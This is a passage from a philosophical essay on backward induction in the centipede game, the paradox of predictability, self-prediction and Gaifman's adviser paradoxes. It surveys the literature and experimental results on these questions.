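Ann stops at move 1 because of what Bob would do if she continued. But the same derivation implies that a rational Ann never continues. So if Bob does get to move, something he assumed about Ann is false, and he has to decide which assumption to give up. Pacuit and Roy (2012) mention two possibilities in *Epistemic Game Theory*. Ann may not believe both that Bob is rational and that he can foresee her next choice, or she may have made a mistake. Either way, the players' rationality is not common knowledge.

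Bob's best move depends on which explanation he accepts. If Ann continued because she expected him to continue, she will stop at move 3, and he should stop now. If she is prone to mistakes, she may continue at move 3 as well, and Bob can then take 6 at move 4. Let *p* be the probability that she continues again. Bob's expected payoff from continuing is 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Stopping gives him 4, so continuing is better if *p* is above 1/3.

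Ann can do this calculation too. If she continues and plans to stop at move 3, she gets 4 if Bob continues and 1 if he doesn't. That is better than the 2 she gets by stopping now if she thinks Bob will continue with probability above 1/3. So she might continue, hoping Bob will take it for a mistake. But if continuing is a good plan for a rational player, Bob has less reason to think it was a mistake. The effect of continuing depends on how Bob would revise his beliefs, which the payoffs don't determine.

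### Aumann's theorem

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that backward induction follows from common knowledge of rationality in games of perfect information, where players move in turn and see all earlier moves. Apt and Simon set out the theorem and its proof in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022).

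In the model, each possible state specifies a strategy for every player, which is a choice for each of that player's possible moves, including moves that play never reaches. A player knows her own strategy but may be unable to tell some states apart, and she knows a statement if it is true in every state that she can't distinguish from the actual one. She is rational if, at each of her moves, there is no alternative strategy that she knows would give her more from that move onwards. The theorem is that in a finite game without relevant ties in the payoffs, the players follow their backward-induction strategies in every state where their rationality is common knowledge.

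The proof also starts at the last move. If Bob's strategy were to continue at move 4, he would know that stopping there would give him more, so he wouldn't be rational. Ann knows he is rational, so she knows his strategy is to stop at move 4. If her strategy were to continue at move 3, she would know that stopping there would give her more, so she wouldn't be rational. Her strategy is therefore to stop at move 3. Bob knows this, and the same reasoning applies to move 2 and then to move 1. The premise is consistent, because it holds in a model with a single state in which both players have their backward-induction strategies.

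So an outside analyst who knows that the players' rationality is common knowledge may derive that Ann stops. Ann can derive it too, and her stopping is then a causal consequence of her modelling. Gödel's theorems don't prevent this, since the derivation takes only four comparisons. (Common knowledge of rationality does imply that Ann knows she herself will act rationally, which conflicts with a view that Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines, that nobody can foresee a choice while still deliberating about it.)

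Under Aumann's definition, whether Bob's strategy at move 2 is rational depends on what Bob knows before the game begins, including that Ann will stop at move 1. It doesn't depend on what he would learn from seeing her continue.

### Binmore, Reny and Bicchieri

In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, Binmore accepts that Aumann's conclusion follows from his premises but thinks the model leaves out something essential, the possibility that a player behaves irrationally. A rational player keeps to the backward-induction path because of what she thinks would happen if she left it. Leaving it would be evidence of irrationality, which the other players would be foolish to ignore when they responded.

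Aumann agreed that decisions require counterfactuals. In a 1995 passage that Bonanno quotes, he wrote that a player must consider what the others would do if she acted differently. Yet he insisted that his theorem implies nothing about what the players would do if play left the backward-induction path. Binmore replies that the theorem then can't establish that staying on the path is rational.

Binmore's example is a centipede with only three moves. It has a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others) where Ann stops at once, but Bob would continue at move 2 with probability 1/3. With the payoffs above, Ann's expected payoff from continuing is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, the same as she gets by stopping. Bob's plan does not affect his payoff because he never gets to move. Binmore thinks that common knowledge of rationality gives no reason to reject this equilibrium.

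Philip Reny raised a related difficulty. If a player makes a move that common knowledge of rationality rules out, the players can no longer have that common knowledge. A theorist therefore can't assume that they would still have it at every point in a game like the centipede.

Cristina Bicchieri also took common knowledge to be the source of the trouble, and her *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988) explores how to do without it. In the four-move game, less is enough. For Ann to stop at move 3, she has to be rational and know that Bob is rational. For Bob to stop at move 2, he has to be rational and know those two things about her. For Ann to stop at move 1, she has to know that Bob meets this condition. If Bob knows no more than he needs to, he can explain Ann's failure to stop at move 1 without giving up anything he knows. He can suppose that she is rational but doesn't realise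 how much he knows about her. He still expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. Common knowledge would exclude this explanation, because Ann would then know everything that Bob knows about her rationality.

### Stalnaker's counterexample

Robert Stalnaker used a model to show that common knowledge of rationality need not lead to the backward-induction outcome. Pacuit and Roy illustrate this with a three-move game that is not a centipede game. Ann moves first and third, and Bob moves second. Each player gets 2 if Ann stops at move 1, 1 if Bob stops at move 2, 0 if Ann stops at move 3, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, both players continue at every move.

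In the state Stalnaker needs, Ann stops at move 1, Bob's strategy is to stop at move 2, and Ann's strategy is to continue at move 3. Both players know this. Stopping at move 1 is rational for Ann, because if she continued, Bob would stop and she would get 1 instead of 2. Continuing at move 3 would also be rational, since she would get 3 instead of nothing.

Bob's strategy looks irrational. He knows that Ann would continue at move 3, so he could get 3 by continuing at move 2, but he gets only 1 by stopping. Under Aumann's definition, this makes Bob irrational, so the state is not one in which everyone is rational.

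But Bob would have to choose only if Ann had continued at move 1 despite knowing that he would stop. That would have been a mistake, and Bob might then wonder whether she would make another. In Stalnaker's model, in the closest state where play reaches move 2, Bob can't tell whether Ann would continue at move 3 or stop and leave them both with nothing. Stopping guarantees him 1, so it can be rational. On this reading both players are rational at every move, and this is common knowledge, yet Ann stops at move 1 and each gets 2 instead of 3.

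### Halpern's comparison

In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern recalls a 1998 round table at which Aumann stated his theorem and Stalnaker then stated the opposite. They seemed to use the same definition, that a player is substantively rational if, for every point at which she might have to move, she would choose rationally if she reached it. Halpern showed in 2001 that both theorems are correct because the two men interpret "if she reached it" differently.

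Aumann and Stalnaker both want this to be stronger than a material conditional, which would be true of every point that play doesn't reach, however foolish the player's plans for that point. Aumann keeps the actual state, including everything Bob knows in it, and asks whether Bob's strategy is good from move 2 onwards. Stalnaker goes to the closest state in which play reaches move 2 and judges Bob's choice by what Bob believes in that state.

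Halpern represents this with a function that picks out the closest state for each actual state and each move. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- Play reaches the move in the state picked out.
- If play already reaches the move in the actual state, the function picks out the actual state.
- The players' strategies from that move onwards are the same in both states.

Stalnaker's model satisfies all three. Halpern adds a fourth condition, that reaching the move doesn't lead a player to consider any new possibilities about how play would go from there. With this condition, common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction. Stalnaker's model violates it, because Bob is certain that Ann would continue at move 3 but would begin to doubt it if she surprised him at move 1. In Aumann's model, beliefs about later play don't change.

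The fourth condition is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. If Bob has seen Ann do something he was certain she wouldn't do, he has some reason to reconsider his other certainties about her. Binmore came to accept a version of Aumann's claim in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), but only on a different interpretation of "knowledge". The fourth condition would hold if knowing something meant never giving it up, whatever one saw later, but few people hold their beliefs about an opponent that firmly.

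Other conditions allow beliefs to change and still lead to backward induction. Pacuit and Roy report that the dominant approach relies on "strong belief", which a player keeps until she receives information that contradicts it. In the centipede game, Ann may have continued at move 1 because she expected Bob to continue, so her move doesn't contradict his belief that she is rational. He can keep that belief and still expect her to stop at move 3.

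Another condition is common belief in future rationality. *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno 2013) credits it to Andrés Perea. Bob may think that Ann's first move was foolish, but he expects her to choose well from now on. This is reasonable if Ann's hand slipped, but much less reasonable if her mistake came from a misunderstanding that she still has.

### A proof without the disputed conditional

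In 1998, Aumann gave a proof for the centipede game itself that avoids the dispute. The proof assumes only that the players start with common knowledge that each of them will choose rationally at any move play actually reaches.

Suppose the latest move that play could reach under that assumption is move 3. Then Ann stops there and Bob gets 3. But at move 2 Bob knew that play would go no further than move 3, so he knew that he would get 3 by continuing and 4 by stopping. Continuing was therefore irrational, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out move 4, where Bob would stop and leave Ann with 3 when she could have had 4 at move 3, and move 2, where he would leave her with 1 when she could have had 2 at move 1. Ann therefore stops at move 1.

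Whether a choice counts as rational can depend on whether it is judged by what the player knew before play or by what the player knows when making it. In Aumann's example, a three-move centipede game, Bob doesn't know before play whether Ann will continue at move 1 and stop at move 3, or stop at once while planning to continue at move 3. If he gets to move, he learns that she will stop at move 3, so he should stop at move 2. But judged only by what he knew before play, continuing at move 2 counts as rational, because he didn't yet know that stopping there would give him a higher payoff. By that standard, Ann can continue at move 1 even when it is common knowledge that both players' actual choices are rational.

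The proof rules out any state in which the assumption holds and Ann continues. But it doesn't determine what Bob would do at move 2 if she continued, and her reason for stopping still depends on that. If she knew that he would continue, stopping would be irrational. In Binmore's equilibrium she stops, as the proof requires, while Bob has a one-in-three chance of continuing. So Aumann's argument about what Ann does needs no assumption about rationality at unreached moves, but it doesn't answer Binmore's question about what continuing would cause.

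### Experiments

Real players often continue. This doesn't refute the theorem, because an experimenter can tell people the rules and the payoffs but can't give them common knowledge of one another's rationality. If the first player continues, that shows only that some premise was false. Perhaps the players' rationality was not common knowledge, or perhaps they cared about something besides their own winnings. Stopping doesn't confirm the premises either, because with the payoffs above, Ann should stop whenever she thinks Bob is less than 1/3 likely to continue, whatever her reasons.

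McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had students play for money, with a new opponent each time. In the basic four-move game, the first player could start by taking 40 cents and leaving 10 for the other player. Each pass doubled the total. First players took the money immediately in about 7 per cent of the four-move games and 1 per cent of the six-move games. When the experimenters quadrupled the stakes in the four-move game, the figure rose to about 15 per cent.

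Passing was usually a good choice in the basic game. A first player who took the money immediately got 40 cents. One who passed got 20 cents if the second player took the money, but could take $1.60 if the second player also passed, as about six in ten did. Passing therefore earned more on average, and a selfish player who expected this behaviour would have passed.

About a quarter of the players who reached the last move passed, which halved their own payoff, and beliefs about the other player can't explain that choice. One explanation is that some people are altruistic. EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics, points out that selfish players who think they might be facing an altruist then have an incentive to imitate one by passing. It also mentions mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key, as a possible explanation. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey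 Centipede Game Experiment* (Cox and James, 2015) repeated the study with anonymous opponents over ten rounds, and play moved towards immediate stopping somewhat faster than in the original.

Chess players are used to working backwards from the end of a game, and they know this about each other. For *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) recruited them at tournaments to play the centipede game. The first player stopped immediately in 69 per cent of games, and every grandmaster who moved first did so. In a laboratory experiment with both students and chess players, students moving first stopped immediately in about 3 per cent of games against other students, but about 30 per cent against chess players. The difference probably comes from what students expected their opponents to do, since facing a chess player doesn't make a student better at backward induction.

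Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff got a very different result in *Checkmate* (2011). Their chess players, who also included grandmasters, almost never stopped at the first move. The same people also played Race to 100. In one version, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent has to leave a total from 91 to 99. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 80 can always get to 90, a player who reaches 70 can always get to 80, and so on. Finding this strategy takes backward induction but no trust in the opponent's rationality, since the strategy wins against anyone.

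Many of the chess players solved Race to 100, but how well they did at it had no systematic connection with how they played the centipede game. Failure to reason backwards therefore doesn't explain why so few of them stopped. They may have expected their opponents to continue, or they may have been willing to give up some money for a larger joint payoff, and the experiment doesn't show which. A player who expects an irrational opponent to continue may be rational herself, but the players' rationality is then not common knowledge, so Aumann's premise fails. If both players value the joint payoff, their rationality could be common knowledge, but the sums of money are then not the payoffs to which his theorem applies.

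## A prediction shown to the person it is about

Ann can work out that she will stop the centipede game at once, and knowing this gives her no reason to choose differently. But some agents act against any conclusion about what they will do. A very simple machine can illustrate the consequences.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds the box a prediction of which light it will turn on, and it turns on the other one. A two-line computer program could do the same with 0 and 1.

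The box lights green when the prediction is "red" and red when it is "green", so no prediction fed into it is right. In general, the box computes a function f from predictions to lights, and a right prediction would be a fixed point of f, an input x with f(x) = x. There are four functions from two colours to two colours. Two are constant, one returns the predicted colour, and the fourth swaps the colours and is the only one with no fixed point.

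An outside analyst who knows the wiring and sees the prediction go in may derive which light comes on. The predictor's modelling produces the prediction, and feeding "red" into the box causes the green light to come on. Feeding in "green" would have caused the red light to come on. This counterfactual is unproblematic because the wiring settles what the box would do with either input.

Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of predictability. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one moment. If the world is deterministic, the laws and that state fix everything that happens later, so the intelligence should be able to calculate which light will come on. But if it has to enter its answer into the box, the answer will be wrong.

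This limits what the predictor can feed in more than what it can know. Suppose it is designed to feed in "red" whenever it finds no answer that would still be right once fed in. It can work out that it will feed in "red" and that the green light will come on, but feeding in "green" would make that prediction wrong.

### Turing's halting argument, line by line

The steps of the puzzle closely match those of Alan Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem, a comparison Dorst makes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*.

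| Step | The box | The halting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose | A predictor always names the right light, even when its prediction goes into the box. | A program H always gives the right answer to whether a given program stops on a given input. |
| Build | A box that does the opposite of the prediction. | A program D that takes a program's code, uses H to find whether that program stops when run on its own code, and does the opposite. |
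| Apply | Feed in the prediction about this very box. | Run D on its own code. |
| One answer | "Red": the box lights green. | "It stops": D runs forever. |
| The other answer | "Green": the box lights red. | "It runs forever": D stops. |
| Conclude | The prediction is wrong. | H is wrong about D, so no such H exists. |

The two arguments differ in where the prediction comes from. The box gets it from outside, so the box argument covers only predictions that reach the box. D contains H and computes the prediction itself, so keeping the prediction secret would not help.

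Suppose H may run forever without answering, but never gives a wrong answer. Then it gives no answer about D run on its own code, since either answer would be wrong. D waits forever for that answer, so we have proved that it never stops, although H can't output this fact. Similarly, we can see that Gödel's sentence is true if PA is consistent, although PA doesn't prove the sentence.

The philosopher Michael Scriven's 1965 version of the paradox is closer to Turing's. Nobody reveals the prediction to the person, but she has the same information as the predictor, so she works out the prediction herself and does the opposite. Ismael notes that this raises the question of who calculates faster. If the predictor has to simulate a person who is simulating the predictor, neither simulation can finish before the other. Speed doesn't matter for the box with the lights, because it always acts after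 it receives the prediction.

### An agent that predicts itself

The predictor and the person predicted can be the same agent. Suppose Ann will raise her left or right hand at noon, and at 11:59 she finishes calculating which it will be and reads the result. If she is determined to defy whatever she reads, her reaction swaps left and right, so no result she could read would be right. If she ignores the result or goes along with it, some result is right. For example, when she chooses between 5 dollars and 10, reading "you will take the 10" gives her no reason to take the 5. The argument therefore works only if Ann is disposed to act against the prediction, not just able to.

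Ismael contrasts two questions that one might put to a machine with a display. The first is "Is the answer about to appear here 'no'?" Whatever the machine displays is wrong. The second is "Is the answer about to appear here 'yes'?" Now whatever it displays is right. She thinks a decision is like an answer to the second question. Whatever Ann decides, she can't be wrong that this is what she decides, so she is free to pick the answer whose effects she prefers. (Whether she may also assign probabilities to her options while deliberating is disputed.)

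The two questions resemble Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability. Löb's theorem shows that Henkin's sentence is provable, but logic leaves the second display open. In a decision, the agent's preferences settle it.

### Popper's argument from Gödel

In 1950 Karl Popper tried to prove a stronger claim, that no machine can fully predict its own future states, even in classical physics. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper saw both a physical obstacle and a logical one of Gödel's type, and concluded that classical physics contains an indeterminacy much like that of quantum mechanics.

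The physical obstacle concerns machines that predict each other. According to Fink's *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Popper argued that a predictor has to amplify weak signals from whatever it studies, so it will also amplify the small disturbances that another predictor causes by studying it. A predictor could predict such machines successfully only from outside their "society".

The logical obstacle arises, for example, if we ask a machine today whether it will be able to tell us next week if the information it then holds is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent machine of the right kind can't prove that its own information is consistent. Popper inferred that the machine can't predict today whether it will answer.

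That doesn't follow, because whether the machine prints an answer by a deadline depends on a finite number of steps, while the consistency of the information depends on infinitely many possible proofs. If the machine is designed to stop at midnight and print an error message, one can predict the error message.

### MacKay and the forecast nobody has to accept

Donald MacKay, a Scottish physicist turned neuroscientist, didn't dispute determinism. In 1960 he argued that even if the brain worked like clockwork, a forecast of someone's choice would not bind the person choosing. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

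1. An observer with a perfect scanner finds that Ann's brain is in state B, without disturbing it.
2. The laws of nature imply that if her brain is in state B, she will do A.
3. Ann's beliefs are part of the state of her brain, and in state B she has not heard the forecast.
4. If the observer tells her the forecast, her brain is no longer in state B, and the forecast loses its basis.
5. So the observer is right to believe the forecast, but it has no "unconditional claim" to Ann's assent.

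MacKay used "unconditional claim" to mean that Ann would be right to believe the forecast and wrong to disbelieve it. He considered an observer who allows for the effect of telling Ann the forecast and finds one that will come true if she believes it. MacKay agreed that she would be right to believe this forecast, but said she wouldn't be wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false.

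The philosopher William Hasker answered with a forecast that also predicts that Ann will believe it. MacKay replied that, as a matter of logic, her disbelief would still have made it false. Hasker then objected that no forecast could meet MacKay's standard, so MacKay's thesis was an uninformative tautology.

An example from Coghill suggests a simpler objection. He never eats beans with a full English breakfast. If an observer told him that he was about to have the breakfast without beans, he would believe it and be right. Coghill uses the case only to show that someone can believe a correct forecast. But he would leave out the beans even if he disbelieved the forecast, so he would be wrong to disbelieve it, and the forecast passes MacKay's own test. Step 4 shows that the original derivation no longer applies once Ann hears the forecast, but she may still do what was predicted.

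Coghill's main charge is that MacKay commits a modal fallacy, a mistake about what is necessary. MacKay treats A as inevitable for the observer but not for Ann. Compare two sentences:

- Necessarily, if her brain is in state B, she does A.
- If her brain is in state B, then necessarily she does A.

On Coghill's reading, determinism supports only the claim that, necessarily, if Ann's brain is in state B, she does A. It does not support the claim that if her brain is in state B, she necessarily does A. That would mean that if her brain is in state B in one possible world, she does A in every possible world. The conditional is therefore necessary for everyone, but the act is not necessary for anyone, including the observer. Ann can accept the conditional too, so the contrast MacKay wanted between her and the observer disappears.

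Coghill proposes a repair using two possible worlds. In one, nobody tells Ann anything, her brain is in state B, and it is true for everyone that she does A. In the other, someone tells her, so her brain isn't in state B, and the conditional implies nothing about whether she does A. He concludes that in the second world she may or may not do A, and that her future is open there even though physics is deterministic.

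The repair removes the fallacy but doesn't show that Ann's choice is open. In the second world her brain is in some other state, and if determinism is true, that state fixes what she does just as B would have. An observer who scans her again can predict her choice. The first forecast leaves it open only in the sense that nobody can now derive it from that forecast.

### Why the perfect predictor fails

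Dorst remarks that the paradox isn't strictly a paradox, since it is logically impossible for a correct prediction to go into a working box. Dorst still thinks we should prefer an explanation of this impossibility if we can find one, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that explains a theorem to one that only establishes it. Philosophers have offered at least four explanations.

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2010), whose account Takács summarises, say the problem arises because the prediction is a physical event inside the world it is about. In a deterministic world, the laws and the past already fix both the prediction and the light. Requiring the two to match adds an equation that may have no solution. An observer outside the universe doesn't face this problem, because the box can't react to their prediction.

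Victor Gijsbers thinks the paradox depends on whether the universe can run the observer's prediction procedure, not on whether the observer is outside the universe. If it can, someone inside can build a machine that runs the procedure and does the opposite of what it predicts. He treats the paradox as an instance of the halting problem. According to Takács, Rummens replied in 2024 that this is a mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents.

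These two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. In both, the light depends on the prediction, because the machine either receives it through a wire or computes its own copy. Keeping the prediction secret prevents only the first kind of dependence. However, someone who watches "red" go into the box and then privately says "green" predicts the light correctly, using a different procedure from the predictor's.

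Ismael denies that determinism would give anyone inside the world the information that Laplace's intelligence needs. In a universe that obeys Newton's laws, the events up to now don't by themselves settle what happens next, because there could be a further body somewhere whose pull changes the outcome. One has to add that nothing else exists, and no amount of local observation establishes that. In special relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so some influences can reach the box in time to affect it but couldn't have reached the predictor before it made its prediction.

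Dorst answers that a predictor with all the relevant facts could correctly guess that there are no others. It would still fail, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

Dorst's own explanation, which Ismael had earlier defended, relies on a theory of laws named after David Hume. On this theory, the laws summarise everything that ever happens rather than making it happen. The prediction and the light are part of what the laws summarise, so the box can ensure that whatever the predictor took to be the laws was not the true summary. Dorst admits that this works only if there are no facts about the future yet when the predictor makes its prediction. That requires a theory of time on which the future doesn't exist, and such theories are hard to reconcile with relativity.

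This is a lot to accept, and there is a simpler place to look for the error. To calculate which light comes on, the predictor has to calculate what it will feed into the box, which is supposed to be the result of the same calculation. A predictor that always feeds in its result therefore can't complete the calculation correctly, whatever the laws are. It could guess the result instead, but then it is guessing the light, and Dorst agrees that it is "perfectly obvious" why that guess can't be right. Ismael makes a similar point in the second half of her paper, where she says every route from the past to the light passes through the prediction. That part of her explanation also applies to the lucky guesser.

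### Does the paradox refute determinism?

Takács claims that it does, or at least that it refutes what Popper called scientific determinism. She defines this as the view that deterministic laws govern all events and that one could in principle calculate every event exactly in advance. She prefers this definition partly because physicists present quantum mechanics as a denial of full predictability.

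If determinism is defined to require that a predictor inside the world be right even about predictions it reveals, the box refutes it. But the box doesn't refute determinism in the usual sense, that the laws and an earlier state fix what happens later. A deterministic world could contain the box and a predictor built to always feed in "red", so that the green light always comes on. Every event would follow from the one before, and the predictor would always be wrong, without contradiction. The argument relies on the box behaving deterministically, since a box that sometimes failed to swap the colours would let some predictions come true.

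Takács also argues that self-prediction is impossible in general. She imagines Peter, whose computer correctly calculates his decision and displays it. Reading the display changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes him. This argument has the same problem as MacKay's step 4, since the change in Peter's brain may not have changed his decision. Takács often says only that the prediction "can" become obsolete.

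She goes further when she summarises Gijsbers as showing that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. Turing's theorem shows that no single program answers every question about every program, but we can still predict that a calculator will return 4 when someone enters 2 + 2.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Fink's intuition is that a prediction could take its own influence into account and still be correct. Economists had already proved this for a large class of public forecasts. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can be right even if people react to it, provided they react continuously, so that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

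Suppose a candidate would get 58 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home when she seems to be well ahead, so if a newspaper predicts a share of x, she actually gets

f(x) = 0.77 − 0.4x.

If the newspaper publishes 58 per cent, she gets 53.8 per cent. If it publishes 53.8, she gets about 55.5. The newspaper can still predict her share correctly by publishing 55 per cent, because x = 0.55 solves the equation x = 0.77 − 0.4x.

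Such a solution exists whenever the result depends continuously on the forecast. A share of the vote lies between 0 and 1, so the result minus the forecast is at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when the forecast is 1. Since this difference changes continuously, it must be zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct.

This argument does not apply to the red and green lights, because no forecast lies between "red" and "green". If the box accepted a probability p of red and then lit red with probability 1 − p, a forecast of one half would be right. The argument can also fail for voters if they react abruptly to the forecast. Suppose the candidate gets 60 per cent of the vote after any forecast below 50 per cent, and 40 per cent after any other. Then no published forecast of her share is correct.

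The theorem guarantees that a right forecast exists, but not that anyone knows the reaction well enough to find it. There may also be several right forecasts. If depositors withdraw their money when they hear that a bank will fail, and otherwise leave it there, "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" can each be right if published. A forecaster who knows this can decide which forecast comes true by choosing which to publish, like Ismael's machine with the second question.

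### One choice and infinitely many

The physicist Seth Lloyd uses the halting problem to explain why people think they are free. He argues that because no program solves the halting problem, a decider can't in general know whether she will reach a decision at all, and the only sure way for her to find out what she will decide is to deliberate. Ismael calls the appeal to computation unnecessary. Even if Ann could quickly simulate her decision, she could see the result and do something else.

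Applying the halting theorem to a single decision raises another problem. A question is undecidable in Turing's sense if it covers infinitely many cases and no one program answers all of them correctly, so a single yes-or-no question is never undecidable. If Ann raises one hand at noon, either a program that prints only "left" or a program that prints only "right" gives the correct answer. We may not know which program is correct, but the halting theorem is not the reason.

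The theorem also doesn't rule out finding out what Ann will decide. If her deliberation is a computation that ends by noon, someone with a description of it and a faster computer can run it and get the answer before she does. A slower computer would give the answer too late, but that is a limit on speed. One program can also find the outcomes of infinitely many choices, if each has a deadline, by running each deliberation up to its deadline.

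For the same reason, autonomy doesn't make an agent undecidable to an outside observer. An agent that has to answer every question within an hour is decidable by the method just described, however independently it forms its views, so an observer could calculate its answers. An agent is undecidable only if we assume it can run arbitrary programs with no limit on time or memory. An idealised computer that runs whatever program it receives satisfies that assumption without having any aims of its own.

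## An adviser who predicts the choice she is advising on

The box with two lights makes every prediction it receives false by lighting the other colour. Someone with no wish to defy a prediction can face a similar problem just by taking expert advice seriously. Gaifman shows this with a story about a loan, in which the adviser is named after Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whose warnings nobody believed.

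Clive asks his friend Eve to lend him $1,000, and promises to repay it in a couple of weeks with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Then she meets Cassandra, who knows them both and has an excellent record of predicting what people will do. Cassandra warns her that Clive will probably not keep his promise, and adds that Eve, being a good soul, will lend him the money anyway.

Not lending is worth 0 to Eve. If she lends, there are three possible outcomes:

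| Outcome of lending | Value to Eve | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with the interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays without the interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Clive never repays | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Lending is worth 8.9 by Eve's probabilities and −3.3 by Cassandra's. Eve weights each value by how much she trusts its source, and she gives Cassandra a weight of 0.8 because of her record. The weighted average is 0.2 × 8.9 + 0.8 × (−3.3) = −0.86, so Eve should refuse.

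But if she refuses, Cassandra was wrong about her, and Cassandra's record gets worse. Suppose Cassandra's weight falls to 0.7. Lending is now worth 0.3 × 8.9 + 0.7 × (−3.3) = 0.36, so Eve should lend. If she lends, Cassandra was right about her, the weight rises above 0.8, and Eve should refuse. The two options are equally good at a weight of about 0.73, and whichever one Eve chooses moves the weight to the side where the other looks better.

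The cycle arises even if Eve doesn't calculate expected utility. Suppose she counts as an expert anyone who has been right at least 80 per cent of the time in five or more predictions. She follows an expert's advice if she has it, and otherwise follows her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's score becomes seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, and she no longer counts as an expert, so Eve should have lent. If Eve lends, the score becomes eight out of nine, and Eve should have taken the expert's advice.

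An outside analyst who knows Eve's formula may derive that neither choice will satisfy it once Eve counts the choice itself as evidence. Eve's modelling makes her trust in Cassandra rise and fall. Lending would cause Clive to have the money. It wouldn't make Cassandra a better judge of people, but it would change what Eve knows about Cassandra's judgement.

Gaifman concludes that Eve can't use an expert's advice to guide a choice and also use that choice to assess the expert. She should leave the prediction about herself out of her deliberation, keep the weight at 0.8, and refuse. The failed prediction then goes on Cassandra's record for future use.

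This works only if Eve doesn't foresee her refusal. If she knew she would refuse, she would already know that Cassandra was wrong about her, and that would be ordinary evidence for lowering the weight. The solution also has an awkward consequence if Clive asks again the next day. Gaifman allows people to take their past choices into account, so Eve can now count the failed prediction and should lend, as she could have foreseen when she refused.

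### A bonus for acting irrationally

In Gaifman's shorter case, which involves no expert and no probabilities, Adam may take either one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. Mr Z, whom Adam trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. A choice is rational here if Adam believes no other option would gain him more.

Without the promised bonus, Adam would take both boxes. So he considers taking only one, as the irrational choice, to collect $110 with the bonus. But if he expects to get $110 that way, taking one box is rational and earns no bonus. Taking both boxes in the hope of $120 fails for the same reason. He might conclude that he can't earn the bonus, ignore it, and take both boxes for $20. But then taking one box seems irrational again, which means it would earn the bonus.

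Gaifman compares this with the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He thinks it states nothing that could be true or false. But Mr Z's promise does state a condition, and one can check afterwards whether Adam met it. If Adam took one box on a whim, he would get the bonus, probably to his surprise. But he can't use the promise as a reason for choosing, so he should take both boxes and be content with $20.

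The same is true of a bonus for acting rationally, although no contradiction arises. Adam takes both boxes and collects $120, but the bonus gives him no further reason to take the second box. If he had to pay someone $11 to open that box, which contains only $10, paying would be irrational, and he would lose the bonus by trying to earn it. Gaifman adds a prophet, Jonah, who gives advice and predicts that the listener will take it. Taking the advice then confirms Jonah's expertise, but Gaifman does not count this as an extra reason for taking it either.

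### The acyclicity principle

These cases illustrate a general rule that Gaifman calls the acyclicity principle. He writes a choice in the form "I make A true, for reasons R". The reasons may refer to A and to the other options, but not in any essential way to the choosing itself. The only exception is for signals to other people, as when someone meets a friend at the airport purely to show the friend that he chose to come.

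Gaifman defends the rule directly, and also by pointing to the paradoxes it prevents. If someone offers Adam $100 for doing A, he has a reason to do A. If the offer is instead for choosing A, and a device attached to his head can detect what he really intends, he can't respond by trying to have the intention, because in Gaifman's view nobody can try to have an intention just in order to have it. This view conflicts with Spohn's answer to the toxin puzzle.

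In terms of probability, the rule requires Eve to treat her choice and a fact as independent if she thinks the choice has no bearing on that fact. In the loan case, Cassandra's record therefore can't make her prediction about Eve more likely to be right. Gaifman admits that this is a substantial constraint, since Eve normally expects a successful forecaster to go on succeeding.

A friend's prediction can still be useful. Suppose Eve has settled her preferences and probabilities, and only a long calculation remains. A friend who knows these and calculates faster tells her, "I know you'll choose A." Eve can stop calculating and choose A. According to Gaifman, she had already chosen whichever option met a certain mathematical condition, and she is using the friend as a calculator. The same applies if the remaining step is a logical deduction. He treats a coin toss similarly, because the choice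 was to let the coin decide, and predicting how it will land is not predicting a choice.

The friend can help because her announcement does not change the result of the calculation. If Eve's formula took the announcement as an input, as it does with Cassandra's prediction, there might be no announcement that would stay correct. But the exception may be too broad, because anyone who always maximises expected utility has settled on a criterion in advance, so one could describe all her decisions as calculation. Gaifman concedes that the boundary between deliberating and carrying out a choice is often blurred, and says that a theorist may have to draw it arbitrarily.

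### Can a deliberating agent predict her own choice?

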